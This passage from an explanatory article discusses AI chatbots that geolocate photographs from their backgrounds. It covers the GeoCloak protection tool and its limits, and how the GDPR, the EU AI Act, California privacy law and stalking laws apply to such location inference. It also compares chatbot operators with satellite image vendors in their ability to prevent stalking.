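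GeoCloak typically takes 8.3 minutes and costs 32 cents to protect one picture, so an album of 200 would take about 28 hours and cost $64. It also needs the true location, so users of the standard version have to send an AI company both the picture and the address they want to hide. They can avoid this by running the system on their own computers with open models, but these protected pictures slightly less well. Wang and colleagues suggest that social media platforms could protect pictures as users upload them. But if a picture had no GPS data, the platform would first have to estimate where it came from, which privacy advocates fear platforms will do.

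Jin and colleagues don't claim to protect people from experts who investigate by hand or from attackers who have private information about them, as most former partners do. An account with many pictures is also harder to protect than a single picture. If a model still locates 14.6 per cent of protected pictures within half a kilometre, it has about a 79 per cent chance of locating at least one of ten pictures from unrelated places. If it locates only 5 per cent, the chance is still about 40 per cent.

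A witness who alters a picture can destroy its value as evidence. A resident who films a missile strike and uses a program to replace the street sign may be safer from the police, but an investigator could place the strike in the wrong town. A prudent witness would keep the original and share it privately with someone trustworthy.

### What the law covers

European data protection law can treat the two users differently because it takes account of purpose. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information relating to an identifiable person, including location data, and the UK kept the same definition after leaving the EU. In *Nowak* (2017), a case about an exam script, the EU's Court of Justice held that information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to them. On that reasoning, the name of an avenue in Oeiras may be personal data when somebody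 uses it to find the person at the window, even if it isn't when it appears in a tutorial. The GDPR also requires countries to allow for journalism.

The GDPR doesn't apply to purely personal or household activity, so it might not cover a stalker who searches alone and tells nobody, although the court reads that exception narrowly. The exception doesn't cover companies that provide the means for such searches. People have a right to object when a company uses their data, but someone whose holiday picture a stranger has uploaded to a chatbot is unlikely to find out. Privacy International finds that existing legal frameworks leave accountability problems that need urgent attention. Responsibility is easy to dispute when one company published the picture, another trained the model and a stranger asked the question.

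The EU AI Act bans some practices, such as building facial recognition databases by scraping pictures indiscriminately, but it doesn't ban locating a photograph from its background. Many of the privacy violations that OpenAI says it never allows closely match the Act's bans, and OpenAI's list leaves out location too. A police tool like Raven could fall into the Act's high-risk class, which includes systems that profile people during criminal investigations, because European law defines profiling to include predicting a person's location or movements. Suppliers of high-risk systems will have to build in logging and human oversight. A general chatbot doesn't count as high-risk just because a stalker can misuse it.

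California's Consumer Privacy Act gives extra protection to "precise geolocation", meaning data derived from a device that locates someone within 1,850 feet (564 m). A location that a model infers from a balcony and a streetlamp in a photo may not count, because it comes from the scene and not from the phone's sensors. The Act also excludes information that people have lawfully made public, which could include pictures on an open account, and it applies to businesses but not individuals.

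Stalking laws apply to individuals whatever tool they use. But in England and Wales the offence requires a course of conduct, meaning acts on at least two occasions, and American laws generally require a pattern too, so a single search for an address is unlikely to count as stalking. A 2024 EU directive gives member states until June 2027 to criminalise repeatedly tracking someone's movements by digital means where serious harm is likely.

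### Why satellite companies have an easier job

Satellite image buyers must specify a place and a date, and they usually pay under a contract. The company can refuse the buyer or, as Planet did in the Gulf, withhold images of an area from nearly everyone. A chatbot's operator doesn't know which place a picture shows until the model has identified it, and the request may be one of millions and come from a free account without a real name. Checks on satellite buyers also fail, as the orders for pictures of Myrhorod suggest, but those orders left records that a regulator could examine.

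Chatbot operators have one advantage over satellite companies, because their users sometimes reveal their intentions. The Florida man described his threats to ChatGPT at length, whereas a satellite order form has no field for the buyer's motives. But a satellite company can withhold the image itself, while a stalker using a chatbot already has the photograph and needs only an interpretation of it.

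Delaying the release of satellite images protects a missile launcher, which can move, but a similar delay would do little to stop a stalker from using a chatbot to find someone's home. If the chatbot waited two weeks before identifying the view from a kitchen window, the person would usually still live there.
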